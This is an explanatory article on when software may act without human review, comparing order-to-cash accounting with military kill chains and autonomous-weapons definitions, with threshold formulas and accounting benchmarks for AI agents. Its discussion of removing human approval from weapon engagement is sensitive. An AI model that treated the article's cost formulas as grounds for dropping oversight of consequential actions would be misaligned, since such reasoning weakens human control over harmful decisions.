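# When AI may act without human review in order-to-cash processing and in weapons

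## Order-to-cash, military targeting and the human in the loop

Order-to-cash is the series of steps from receiving a customer's order to recording the payment. Any company that sells on credit has some version of it. For a long time, clerks did nearly all of the work, typing in orders, looking up what customers already owed, posting invoices and telephoning those who were late paying. Military targeting is the process of choosing what to act against and matching a response to it. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* treats it as a command function, which commanders must oversee and cannot leave to one group of specialists. Software now does a growing part of both jobs, so someone has to decide whether a person must still approve each action before it happens.

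Order-to-cash processing and military targeting are worth comparing because both can use the same routing rule, in which the software acts on cases where its confidence is high and passes the rest to a person. However, a company can usually reverse a wrong invoice and will usually hear about it because customers complain, while an army cannot take back a strike and may never learn whom it hit. An enemy also works hard to fool targeting software, while most customers just want a correct bill. Some people also object to a machine killing anyone, however rarely it errs.

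### From order to payment

Companies divide the order-to-cash chain in slightly different places, but a common version has seven steps: order entry, credit check, fulfilment, invoicing, cash application, disputes and deductions, and collections.

Suppose a hotel orders 200 chairs at $90 each from a furniture wholesaler. In *order entry*, the wholesaler turns the hotel's email into a record of the chair model, quantity, price and delivery address. It then runs a *credit check*, because the hotel will pay later and the wholesaler is in effect lending it $18,000. The hotel already owes $27,000, and the new order would bring its debt to $45,000. That is under its $50,000 limit, so the order goes ahead. The wholesaler then picks, packs and ships the chairs (*fulfilment*) and sends a bill for $18,000, due in 30 days (*invoicing*).

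Four of the chairs arrive broken. On day 28 the hotel sends $17,640 for the 196 good ones by bank transfer, without an invoice number. *Cash application* means matching a payment to the invoices the payer meant to settle. Here it takes some guesswork because no open invoice is for $17,640, so a clerk or a program has to notice that the sum equals one invoice minus the price of four chairs. The missing $360 is a deduction, an amount the customer has held back. Whoever handles *disputes and deductions* checks the delivery record and either credits the hotel or asks for the money. *Collections* means chasing overdue payments, and there should be none to chase here because the hotel paid early.

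That last point depends on the match being right. If the software had credited the transfer to a different hotel, the invoice for the chairs would still look unpaid. The hotel that paid would get reminders, and its next order might fail the credit check because of a debt it had already settled. Shah, Chalmers and colleagues write in *Order-to-cash process*, a page for clients of the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte, that each function in the chain depends on accurate data from the one before. They say the chain most often breaks where data come in no fixed format, where exceptions pile up faster than people can review them, and where control gaps come to light only in an audit. They would have software read documents, predict payment dates and escalate when necessary, and would leave credit decisions, dispute resolution and customer relationships to people. Deloitte sells systems of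 this kind, so it has an interest in describing them favorably.

### From sighting to strike

The military counterpart is the kill chain, which has six steps in American doctrine: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The list of steps grew out of a 1996 speech in which General Ronald Fogleman, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, predicted that it would become possible to "find, fix or track, and target" anything moving on the Earth's surface. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000), "engage" and "assess" were added later.

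Sandboxx's *What is a kill chain and why it matters for modern militaries* explains the early steps. To *find* is to use intelligence to identify the intended target. To *fix* is to work out its coordinates, and to *track* is to follow its movements so the coordinates stay accurate. To *target*, which is narrower here than "targeting", is to choose the weapon and the aircraft or launcher that will carry it. To *engage* is to carry out the action, and to *assess* is to find out what it did. The sequence need not end in a death, and The Lightning Press' *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)* applies the same six steps to airdrops and information operations.

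Strictly speaking, these are the steps of *dynamic* targeting, which deals with targets that turn up too late to be included in the plan, while *deliberate* targeting deals with targets that planners can schedule in advance. The U.S. Air Force warns against confusing this difference in timing with the difference between moving and fixed targets.

*It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) describes an air strike made two weeks into the invasion of Iraq. At about 2 p.m. on 7 April 2003, a report placed Saddam Hussein in a Baghdad neighbourhood. At 2:48 p.m. a B-1 bomber changed course to attack, and by 3 p.m. there was a large crater at the target. Hussein survived, and American soldiers captured him that December. The bombs had landed where they were aimed, but he was either somewhere else or out of their reach. A weapon can therefore hit the chosen spot when the choice itself is wrong, and the accuracy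 of that choice matters most when software starts to make it.

Software can take over some steps of a process and leave others to people. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes three to six people working together to hit a target in Ukraine with a single small drone. One flies it, one watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, one prepares the explosive, and a commander decides whether to engage. A program that steers the drone could replace the pilot while leaving that decision to the commander, and disputes about autonomous weapons are mostly about the decision to engage.

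### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and officials use three terms for a person's role in such a system's decisions. With a *human in the loop*, a person must approve each action before it happens. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a *human out of the loop*, no person approves or supervises individual actions.

The U.S. Department of Defense sets out its own vocabulary in *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), its directive governing such weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, matches the two vocabularies roughly as follows. The office examples are the furniture wholesaler's.

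| Position of the person | Matching payments | Closest Pentagon category | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | A clerk approves each proposed match before the software records it | Semi-autonomous | Selects the target or a specific group of targets; the weapon may then home in by itself |
| On the loop | The software records matches while a clerk watches and can halt it | Operator-supervised autonomous | Watches the weapon select and engage targets, and can stop it |
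| Out of the loop | The software records matches overnight with nobody watching | Autonomous, without supervision | Activates the weapon and takes no further part |

The Pentagon's glossary classifies an operator-supervised weapon as a kind of autonomous weapon, because it too can select and engage targets without further input once someone has switched it on. The Congressional Research Service treats the two as separate categories and applies the term "full autonomy" to the one with the human out of the loop. So when an official calls a weapon autonomous in the Pentagon's sense, an operator may or may not be watching it.

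The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a group instead of a single target, so one decision can cover several strikes. The U.S. Department of Defense limits the selection to a "discrete group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and rules out a general class, such as every tank of a certain model. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* tests this limit with an imagined case. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The definition does not settle whether the operator's decision still covers each tank that the drones now hunt one by one. A milder form of the same problem arises when a manager approves 500 invoices with one click, because it is hard to call that click an approval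 of each invoice.

It can also be unclear which machine is the weapon. If command software picks a target and sends a drone to it, the drone has not selected the target. CSIS would extend the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it runs in a munition or in the system that directs one. In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the White House ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, which gave the Pentagon an opportunity to consider this change. The deadline passed in early September, but no new text appears to be public, so the 2023 definitions are still the ones to use.

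### When a machine could act alone but does not

All of these labels depend on more than hardware. The Pentagon's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on what the weapon's users intend it to do, and the machine may be capable of much more.

The Altius 600 and 700, drones made by the American defence company Anduril, are plausibly autonomous by capability, operator-supervised in the company's marketing and semi-autonomous in reported practice. According to Just Security, drones linked through Anduril's Lattice software can recognise and track targets by themselves and hunt as a coordinated swarm. Anduril markets the drones as having an operator "on the loop", meaning that the aircraft can complete a whole mission unaided while a person supervises and can step in. In use, people have reportedly kept tighter control, with a human in the loop. Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023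 interview that once an Altius has identified a potential target, the operator must still decide whether to engage or abort.

The only evidence here is a manufacturer's description and its chief executive's word, which is not much to go on for how units behave under fire. Just Security attributes the restraint to both the system's design and standard operating procedure, and the difference between the two matters whatever the truth about the Altius. If the drone cannot strike until someone presses a key, removing the person means changing the machine, but if only a rule requires the key press, a new order is enough. The wholesaler's matching program may likewise be able to record every payment unaided, and only a setting sends each match to a clerk first. Changing that setting takes a minute, but whether anyone should change it depends on how often the program is right, which is harder to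 measure than it sounds.

### What "accurate" means

*Accuracy* is the share of cases that a system gets right. It does not distinguish between two kinds of mistake. A *false positive* is a yes that should have been a no, as when the program matches the hotel's payment to an invoice that the hotel did not mean to pay, or a weapon treats a bus as a missile launcher. A *false negative* is a no that should have been a yes, as when the program misses a good match and leaves it for a clerk, or a ship's defences ignore an incoming missile. In the office, false positives are the main concern because a clerk can handle a missed match in a few minutes, but on the ship either mistake can kill people.

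When real targets are rare, a system can have a high accuracy figure and still miss every target, or be wrong about half the vehicles it picks out. Suppose there are 1,000 vehicles on a road, of which 10 are military and 990 are civilian. A system that labels every vehicle civilian gets 990 right, so it is 99% accurate but useless. A system that finds all 10 military vehicles but also labels 10 civilian ones as military is also 99% accurate, yet half of the vehicles it would attack are civilian.

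Many systems also attach a *confidence score* to each output, an estimate of how likely the output is to be right. The program might propose the hotel's invoice with a score of 0.97. The score is useful only if outputs with that score are right about 97 times in 100, a property called *calibration*. If the scores are calibrated, a company can set an *automation threshold*. The software acts without review on outputs that score above the threshold, and clerks review the rest.

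Clerks misread remittance notes and analysts misidentify vehicles, so software should be compared with the people it would replace rather than with perfection. The *human baseline* is those people's error rate on the same cases. Suppose a program makes 15 errors in 1,000 payments and clerks make 30. If both processed the same 1,000 payments, the program made half as many errors. But if the program processed the simple payments and the clerks processed those with no invoice number and $360 missing, the error counts don't show which is better at the job.

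A baseline does not settle by how much a system should beat it, or whether beating it is enough. The U.S. Department of Defense directive refers to reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" and makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but it contains no numbers. For both the hotel's payment and the tank in the scattered formation, the open question is what accuracy, shown by what evidence, would justify removing the person's approval, and which objections would remain once a system had reached it.

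## How order-to-cash software acts without review

When a customer pays, the wholesaler usually gets two pieces of information. The bank statement shows the amount, the date, the payer's name and perhaps a short reference. The *remittance advice*, which often comes by email, lists the invoices the customer is paying and anything it has held back. Cash application software combines the two, looks for open invoices that fit, scores each candidate, and either records the best match or leaves the payment for a clerk. If the invoice number is there and the amount agrees to the cent, this is a simple lookup. The hotel's payment is harder to match because it is $360 short and has no invoice number.

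### How the software scores a match

Oracle, a large American seller of accounting software, publishes its method for matching payments to invoices in *AutoMatch Combined Weighted Thresholds*. The company chooses weights for the customer's details, the invoice number and the amount, which add up to 100%, and sets two thresholds for the total score. If the score is above the upper threshold, the software applies the payment by itself. If the score falls between the two thresholds, the software recommends the invoice and a person decides. Below the lower threshold, the software recommends nothing.

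In Oracle's worked example, the upper threshold is 75%. The software compares a payment of 120.65 with an invoice for 127. The payment is short because the customer took a 5% discount it had not earned.

| | On the payment | On the invoice | Similarity | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer number | 1005 | 1001 | 75% | 20% | 15 |
| Invoice number | 1001 | 10010 | 80% | 70% | 56 |
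| Amount | 120.65 | 120.65 after discount | 100% | 10% | 10 |
| Total | | | | | 81 |

The score of 81% is above the 75% threshold, so the software posts the payment without review, even though the customer and invoice numbers were wrong and the customer paid too little. The match may still be right, because people do drop digits when they type. But the score measures similarity, not the chance that the match is right. According to Oracle's *How AutoMatch Recommendations Are Calculated*, the software counts the changes needed to turn one number into the other, divides by the length of the longer number, and subtracts the result from 1. More than 40 numbers differ from a five-digit invoice number by one digit, and each would score 80%. A company that numbers its invoices in sequence will often have several invoices with such numbers open at once.

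Small choices in the formula can also decide whether a person sees the payment. In another of Oracle's examples, a payer quotes invoice 10010, which does not exist, and the software finds 10001. Oracle counts the swapped digits as one change, so the score is 80%, and with a threshold of 70% the payment posts automatically. The textbook version of the formula would count the swap as two changes and give 60%, so the payment would not post automatically.

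Under the settings in the table, the hotel's $17,640 payment earns 20 points because the customer's details match. It earns none of the 70 points for an invoice number because it doesn't include one. Even if the amount earned its full 10 points, the total would be 30. A company can allow for some shortfalls. Oracle's *AutoMatch Amount Weight Exceptions* covers amounts net of tax, freight or an unearned discount, but not a shortfall for four broken chairs, so the payment will probably go to a clerk.

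Whether a clerk does get the payment depends on another setting. When the software cannot match a payment or has no invoice information, it falls back on a list of simpler rules, as Oracle's *How is an AutoCash rule set selected and used?* describes. The company chooses the rules and their order. Suppose the $27,000 that the hotel already owed is a single invoice for beds, on 90-day terms and not yet due. Of the six rules in Oracle's *Examples of Using Each AutoCash Rule*, "Match Payment with Invoice" finds no invoice for $17,640. "Clear the Account" fails because the hotel owes $45,000 in total, and the rules for past-due invoices do not apply because no invoice is past due. But if the company's list includes "Apply to the Oldest Invoice First" and the company allows part payments, the software applies all $17,640 to the invoice for the beds. The chairs then appear unpaid, and in two days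 they will be overdue. A clerk would have had a fair chance of recognising the deduction.

SAP, Oracle's German competitor, runs fixed rules first, then sends any payments they don't match, along with the list of open invoices, to a model that learns from past matches. The model can learn the habits of particular customers, so if the hotel has paid short for breakages before, it may well propose the invoice for the chairs. In SAP's version for contract accounting, the software posts a match automatically only if the model's confidence is above the company's setting, the invoice is still open, and the match satisfies all the other clearing rules. SAP's *Step 5* describes a related set-up in which clerks cannot work on a payment while it is waiting for the model. They get it back if the model has nothing to propose.

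In SAP's *Setting Up Cash Application Integration (1MV)*, whoever installs the software trains the model, looks at benchmark results, and then sets a target accuracy for proposals and a separate confidence level for automatic clearing. Benchmark results are a better basis for a threshold than the similarity between two strings of digits. However, the model learns from matches that clerks made, so if a clerk applied a payment to the wrong invoice and nobody complained, the model learns that mistake as a correct answer.

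Companies often handle very small differences with a simple rule. Workday, another maker of accounting software, gives the example of writing off every invoice under a dollar that is more than 30 days past due. A wrong write-off of that size costs less than the phone call to check it.

### What a touchless rate leaves out

Sellers of this software often quote the touchless rate, the share of cases processed with no human action. Emagia's *How to Automate Cash Application in SAP S/4HANA* puts automatic matching at 70–85% for SAP's own tool and 90–95% for AI platforms such as Emagia's. Emagia competes with SAP's tool, so both ranges deserve some suspicion. The figure in SAP's *Reduce accounts receivable matching effort by 71%* is a reduction in effort, not a touchless rate. Effort can fall a long way while clerks still approve every match, because approving a good proposal is quicker than searching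 for the invoice.

These percentages don't measure errors. The oldest-invoice rule could bring the touchless rate near 100% whether or not its matches were right. Suppose the wholesaler gets 40,000 payments a year. With a high threshold, the software posts 80% of them, or 32,000, and gets 0.5% of those wrong, which makes 160 errors. A manager then lowers the threshold, and the software posts 92%. The extra 4,800 payments have weaker scores, so suppose 5% of them go to the wrong invoice, adding 240 errors. The touchless rate has risen by 12 points, while wrong matches have risen from 160 to 400.

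Those 400 errors can stay hidden for a long time. Clerks see only the payments that the software could not match, so they never look at the ones it matched to the wrong invoice. The monthly check against the bank will not find them either, because the wholesaler received the money and recorded it. If the software picked the wrong invoice for the right customer, even that customer's total balance is correct. The error is discovered only if the hotel gets a reminder for chairs it has already paid for and someone there complains.

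The rate also depends on whether it is a share of payments, invoices or dollars. One large customer may settle 300 invoices with a single transfer, and if that transfer needs a clerk, the company can report one exception or 300. A buyer comparing two products should ask each seller which measure it uses.

### Which mistakes a company can take back

Letting software handle cash application alone is fairly low-risk, because an accountant can reverse a wrong match in minutes once someone has found it. The risk varies a good deal among the other steps.

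| Step | What software can do alone | Who bears an error first | How it comes to light | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order entry | Turn an email into an order | Seller | Customer queries the confirmation or gets the wrong goods | Easily until the goods ship |
| Credit check | Release or hold an order | Seller if the buyer defaults, buyer if the seller refuses | Default appears months later; a wrong refusal may never appear | It can change the limit but not recover the goods or the sale |
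| Fulfilment | Release goods for shipping | Seller | Customer reports it | Only by paying for a return |
| Invoicing | Send the bill | Customer if it is too high, seller if too low | Customers report high bills more readily than low ones | Yes, with a corrected invoice |
| Cash application | Record a match | Customer whose invoice stays open | Complaint or disputed reminder | Yes, but not the reminders already sent |
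| Deductions | Credit small claims | Seller if the claim is false | Check against delivery records, or never | Yes, at the price of an argument |
| Collections | Rank accounts and send reminders | Customer | Customer protests | It can correct the record but not unsend the letter |

The danger in order entry is that a mistake goes unnoticed until the order ships. If the software reads the hotel's order for 200 chairs as 2,000, a confirmation email lets the hotel object, and a limit on unusual quantities lets the wholesaler catch the error. Both checks cost little to run, and neither requires a clerk to approve every order.

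Mistaken credit refusals are harder to detect than mistaken approvals. If the software approves a customer who never pays, the loss eventually appears in the accounts, but a customer it refuses buys elsewhere, and the company never learns whether they would have paid. A company that judges its credit software only by bad debts will therefore tend to think stricter settings are better.

Customers can adapt to a rule that approves deductions automatically. Suppose the wholesaler credits every damage claim below $500 without review, because checking one costs more than it saves. The rule correctly credits the hotel's $360 claim, and it was sensible for the claims that came in before buyers knew about it. But buyers may notice that nobody questions claims of this size, and some may begin to claim $490 for broken chairs in every delivery, whether or not any were broken.

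Collections software can rank overdue accounts and send the first polite reminder by itself. Oracle's design keeps a person in the later steps. Its *Customer Prioritization and Next Best Action Criteria Document* defines how to rank accounts and which next action to recommend to collectors. Keeping a person in those steps seems reasonable, since a wrongly pursued customer may suffer harm that correcting the ledger does not repair.

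### Language models and the monthly close

*Language-model agents* can attempt much more than the matching programs described so far, which do one narrow job. These agents are built on models such as Claude or GPT, and they open files, operate accounting software and take many steps in a row. The most cited warning about them is AccountingBench, a 2025 test by the research company Penrose. The models closed the books of a real software business month after month, using a year of its financial data, and Penrose compared the results with a human accountant's. Penrose's researchers say in Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025) that the best models were typically within 1% of the accountant's balances after the first month, but that later balances were more than 15% off, or about half a million dollars.

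The errors grew because each month started from the previous month's books. A model would record a transaction before it had correctly interpreted the source documents, have trouble correcting the entry later, and then build on it. A test of a single month would have shown good bookkeeping. A company considering removing review could therefore overestimate a model's accuracy on a series of linked cases if it tested the cases separately.

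The models from that test are now well out of date. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer ones on 160 tasks set in ten invented companies. Benchek works at Mercor, which also sells expert-made data to AI developers. Accountants wrote the tasks and about 14 yes-or-no criteria for each, and a separate AI model graded the answers against them. Claude Fable 5 came first, meeting 56.4% of the criteria overall and 59.4% on reconciliation, the category closest to cash application. But no model got more than 2.6% of the tasks fully right in all eight attempts, and for 58% of the tasks, no model got a fully right answer in any attempt.

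Most of these failures came from misreading a document rather than failing to find the right one. In one case, Claude Fable 5 treated a program director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 of restricted money. A wholesaler's software could similarly treat a salesperson's friendly email as approval for a discount.

The scores are low partly because Benchek and colleagues chose tasks on which three earlier models had done badly. Scores are also rising. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* listed Claude Opus 5.5 first with 61.8% in late September 2026, and by late November the top score in Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* was 71.5%. Mercor had cut the set to 100 tasks by then, which may explain part of the rise. Even in the newer results, the best models fully complete only a small share of tasks at the first attempt.

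Human accountants don't do well on such tasks either. For *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, Barton (2026) hired 12 licensed accountants with an average of five and a half years' experience and gave them simplified versions of four of the tasks. They averaged about 37%. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts and took less than ten minutes each time, while most of the accountants' attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Barton points out that the tasks were first designed to make AI models fail, that one overlooked number could ruin a score, and that the accountants had no colleagues to ask. Still, the result should concern a company that keeps human review because it assumes people get the work right.

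Opus 5's scores also varied widely with the choice of tasks. It was perfect on Barton's four tasks but scored 54.5% on the full benchmark in Mercor's September list. The wholesaler could not predict from either score how well Opus 5 would handle the wholesaler's payments.

Models score higher on shorter tasks. *The 2026 Accounting AI Benchmark*, from the accounting software company DualEntry, has 101 brief invented tasks, such as drafting a $5,500 invoice for IT services. In November 2026 the best models passed 91.1% of them, and one of these models, Gemini 4 Argon, passed 86.1% in all three of its runs. Scores on accounts receivable, which covers invoices and customer payments, ranged from 33.3% to 91.7%, but this area has only 12 tasks, so the lowest score was 4 right and the highest was 11.

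Three models classified every transaction correctly in DualEntry's test. In 2025, the accounting company Digits found no general-purpose model above 70% on 17,792 real transactions from small businesses, according to Public Accountant. Some of the improvement is real progress, and some is probably because transactions like "a $450 payment to Staples" are easy to classify. Financial analysis, which involves more research than record-keeping, remains harder. The top score in Vals AI's *Finance Agent* was 69.47% in November 2026.

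These tests don't show whether errors still pile up over a year, because Benchek and colleagues froze each company at one month-end and DualEntry gives each model a freshly restored set of books. A model that improves on single closes should also accumulate fewer errors, but a company would want to see that over several months before it stopped checking the model's work.

### Letting fixed rules check the model

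Ordinary software can catch some of a language model's bookkeeping mistakes by checking that the accounts balance, although accounts that balance can still include a made-up invoice. *FinBalance* (2026) tested six models on 710 sets of invented accounting documents, and the best model produced an exactly correct balance sheet 46% of the time. When a conventional ledger program calculated the differences and returned them to the model, the share of exact balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points in three families of models. However, smaller models then became 13 to 52 points worse at identifying inconsistencies in the documents.

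Theodoro and Theodoro (2026) ask in *Priced, not passed* whether the model should make the judgments at all. They invented Brazilian companies, put errors into their tax filings, and scored each audit by the cost of its mistakes. A missed error costs the likely fine, and a false alarm costs 250 reais of professional time. On clean documents, a good set of fixed rules lost an average of 108 reais per company, while the best language-model agent lost 5,699. The gap was much smaller on badly scanned documents, where the rules lost 4,937 reais and the agent lost 5,986, because the rule-based software could no longer read the pages.

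In a later round with 60 companies, Theodoro and Theodoro added an agent's findings to those of the rules. The agent contributed 9 real errors and 123 false alarms. It did better when it only transcribed the scanned pages and left the decisions to the rules. That arrangement cost less than the rules-plus-agent combination for 54 companies and more for none. Theodoro and Theodoro call these results exploratory because one of their checks on the scoring failed. Auditing tax filings also differs from matching payments, but the same division of labour would suit cash application well. A language model can read the hotel's untidy email about four broken chairs, and a fixed rule can confirm that four times $90 is $360.

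### The business case for and against a clerk

The most obvious reason to remove review is the cost of the reviewer's time. If a clerk needs three minutes to check each proposed match, checking the wholesaler's 40,000 payments takes 2,000 hours a year, about one full-time job. Software costs far less per task. Barton put the cost of each criterion met at $0.21 for Claude Opus 5 and $10.35 for the accountants. Kurkiewicz (2026), in *GLM 5.2 is (nearly) as accurate as a human book-keeper*, reports that an AI model prepared a small British company's quarterly tax return for $2.73 in computing costs. An outside accountant typically charges at least £750. The net tax figure was 7 pence off. But the test covered one return with 59 transactions and was run by a company with a bookkeeping product to promote, and the model received notes explaining anything it could not have worked out from the bank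 feed and receipts.

Posting payments faster also prevents mistaken credit holds. Until a clerk posts the hotel's $17,640 payment, its account still shows $45,000 owed against a $50,000 limit. If the hotel orders another $10,000 of furniture that afternoon, the credit check will block the order. If software had posted the payment overnight, the order would go through and both companies would benefit.

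A company can still get a good part of these benefits while keeping review. In a Stanford and MIT study described in Public Accountant, accountants who used AI bookkeeping tools finished the monthly close 7.5 days sooner on average and moved 8.5% of their time from data entry to work such as talking to clients and checking quality. Quality did not fall, and the accountants were still doing the job. So when a seller promises savings from full automation, the fair comparison is with a clerk who has good software, which makes the extra savings smaller.

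Fraud is a reason to keep people at some steps and automate others. If someone impersonates a hotel and asks for 200 chairs to be sent to a new address, a clerk who knows the hotel may call to check. But a clerk who both receives and records payments can steal one customer's money and cover the gap with the next customer's, and automatic matching makes this theft harder.

Rare cases are a better reason to have a clerk review matches. A model trained on past matches has few relevant examples when two customers merge or a parent company starts paying for its subsidiaries. It may still assign high confidence to a wrong match because the payment resembles many ordinary ones. A clerk can make the same mistake, but can also call the customer to check.

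Auditors will also want to know why the company trusts its records. A clerk's approval leaves a name and a date, although it doesn't prove that the clerk looked carefully. For a match that no one approved, the company needs to keep the score, the threshold in force that day and the name of the person who set the threshold. Fulmore (2026), in *Before You Let the Agents Run the Close*, advises companies to put five controls in writing before they use agents, and presents the list as a preview of what auditors will ask. Internal-control law may already require some of this.

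The wholesaler has little reason to have a clerk check payments with the right invoice number and the exact amount, and could stop doing so now. The case for checking is stronger for the hotel's payment and for the several thousand a year that fall between the two. For those, whoever sets the threshold has to weigh three minutes of a clerk's time against the harm a wrong match would do.

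## Calculating the accuracy at which review can stop

Checking an output is worth paying for only if the check prevents more harm than it costs. Take 1,000 of the wholesaler's harder payments. Each takes more than three minutes to check, so assume a review costs $5. An uncaught wrong match costs $200 in staff time, mistaken reminders and lost goodwill. The clerk misses a fifth of the software's errors.

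If the software gets 95% of these payments right, it makes 50 errors, which cost $10,000 if nobody checks. Checking costs $5,000, and the 10 errors the clerk misses cost another $2,000, so review saves $3,000. If the software gets 98% right, its 20 errors cost $4,000 without review and $5,800 with it, so the clerk's time is better spent on other work. The automation threshold is therefore between 95% and 98%.

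### The formula

Let *p* be the chance that an output is right, *L* the loss from an uncaught error, *c* the cost of a review, and *q* the share of the software's errors that the reviewer misses. Acting without review has an expected cost of (1 − p) × L. With review, the expected cost is c + q × (1 − p) × L. Ignoring for now any correct outputs that the reviewer spoils, acting without review is at least as cheap when

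p ≥ 1 − c / ((1 − q) × L)

For the payments above, the threshold is 1 − 5/160, or 96.9%. For an error that costs $50,000, such as shipping a very large order to an impostor, it is 99.9875%, or one error in 8,000. If an error costs less than $6.25, the threshold falls below zero and a $5 review is not worth doing at any accuracy.

The *p* in the formula applies to a single output, or to a group of outputs with similar scores. A program that is right 97% of the time on average might be right 99.9% of the time on half its payments and 94.1% on the other half. Its average is above the 96.9% threshold, but the company should still have a clerk check the less accurate half.

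The cost of a review can also change from day to day. When clerks have a backlog, each check delays the work behind it, and *Queue & AI* (2026) adds the cost of this delay to the cost of the reviewer's time. If a busy month-end doubles the total cost of a check to $10, the accuracy threshold for the $200 error drops from 96.9% to 93.75%. A company following the formula therefore checks least when it is busiest, so it should make sure that unusual payments aren't concentrated on those days.

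### Reviewers who miss errors and reviewers who add them

A worse reviewer lowers the threshold. If the clerk misses half of the errors instead of a fifth, the threshold for the $200 error falls from 96.9% to 95%, even though the software is no better. Review that catches fewer errors is worth paying for only if the software makes more of them. The formula compares only this reviewer with no reviewer, but a company with a poor reviewer could also find a better one.

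Reviewers also spoil correct outputs, as when a clerk "fixes" a match that was right. Let *s* be the share of correct outputs that the reviewer spoils, and assume that a spoiled output costs as much as an uncaught error. Review then costs c + q × (1 − p) × L + s × p × L, and the threshold becomes

p ≥ 1 − (c/L + s) / (1 − q + s)

| Loss from an error | Misses 20%, spoils none | Misses 50%, spoils none | Misses 20%, spoils 1% |
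|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 96.9% | 95.0% | 95.7% |
| $50,000 | 99.9875% | 99.98% | 98.8% |

The effect is largest where errors are expensive. If the reviewer spoils one correct output in 100, the tolerable error rate for the $50,000 mistake rises from one in 8,000 to about one in 80, and raising the stakes further barely changes it. Software that is right 99.5% of the time makes 50 errors in 10,000 outputs. The reviewer catches 40 of those and adds about 100. Very high stakes alone therefore justify a human check only if the reviewer rarely spoils correct outputs.

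Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives a more general version with a single probability that an error remains after review, whether the reviewer missed it or introduced it. That probability has to be measured with real reviewers, but the paper is purely theoretical and includes no such measurements.

The accuracy at which review can stop may not be stable either, because people who trust the software check less. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who chooses how long to look for an error. In one example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and an error that slips through takes up ten hours of somebody's time. Checking is worthwhile if the AI is wrong more than about 0.85% of the time. Above that error rate, a worker who judges the AI's reliability correctly lets the same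 share of errors through however good the AI is, because they spend less time checking a better AI's work. So an improvement from 90% to 99% accuracy would make the work faster but no more correct.

A worker who trusts the AI too much misses more errors. Lijo tested this with an AI model as the reviewer, checking briefs that contained nine figures each. When the instructions gave the drafter's true error rate, the reviewer let no wrong figures through. When they understated the rate by a factor of ten, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs. People may behave differently, but if they also check less when they trust the AI more, a company would have to measure *q* again after the software improves.

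### Chow's rule and calibration

The idea of a calculated threshold goes back to C. K. Chow, who worked out in 1970 when a pattern-recognition system should decline to answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) restates Chow's rule for a yes-or-no question. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and c for declining, the system should answer only when its probability of being right is above 1 − c. With c = 0.2, that probability must be above 80%. This is the formula above with L set to 1 and a reviewer who never errs.

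Chow's rule requires true probabilities, and software supplies only estimates. A model might report 99% confidence on a group of payments but get only 95% of them right. Since 99% is above the 96.9% threshold, the company would post them without review and expect to save $3.40 on each. But each unreviewed payment would cost $10 in expected errors, while a reviewed one would cost $7. Over 10,000 payments, the company would lose $30,000 instead of saving the $34,000 it expected.

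Calibration does not have to be perfect everywhere. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) point out in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* that a score only has to fall on the correct side of the threshold. A model that reports 97.5% when the truth is 99.5% does no harm, because the company would post the payment either way. But for the $50,000 error, the score has to distinguish 99.98% from 99.99%, and few models have enough recorded outcomes at that level to show whether their scores can do so.

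Errors in the probabilities also weaken the case for a single threshold. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, by Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. If the model tends to be overconfident about payments with no invoice number, the wholesaler could set a higher threshold for those.

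The score means very little for cases that are very unlike the training data. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish *ambiguity*, where familiar evidence supports conflicting answers, from *novelty*, where the training data contains nothing similar. Many common models are trained only to separate one answer from another, so their scores can reflect ambiguity but not novelty. A matching model can therefore give a wrong match a high score after two customers merge. A separate filter that detects unfamiliar payments can send these to a clerk before the score is used.

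### Errors that a good average hides

Lonkar is mainly concerned with software that reads invoices, bank statements and remittance advice. Developers usually grade such software by the share of characters or words it gets wrong. But misreading 1,250.00 as 12,500.00 does much more harm than misspelling a street name, which rarely matters. In one of Lonkar's invented examples, a bank statement shows a payroll debit of 480,000. If the software reads every digit correctly but drops the minus sign, it records a payment out as a payment in, even though it got only one character wrong.

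Any weighted average can hide this kind of failure. Suppose amounts count for 10% of a system's score. A system that gets every amount wrong and everything else right scores 90%, more than a system that is 85% accurate on everything, including amounts. Lonkar proves that the same reversal is possible whatever weights the company chooses.

The remedy is a set of pass-or-fail limits, which Lonkar calls *non-compensatory gates*. The company sets separate maximum error rates for amounts, signs, currencies, account identifiers, dates and the matching of figures to the right row. A system that exceeds any limit may not act without review, however well it does on the rest. To pass a gate, the upper end of the statistical uncertainty around the measured error rate must be under the limit, which can take thousands of test cases to show. If no threshold satisfies every gate, the company keeps its reviewers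 and may not loosen the limits after seeing the results.

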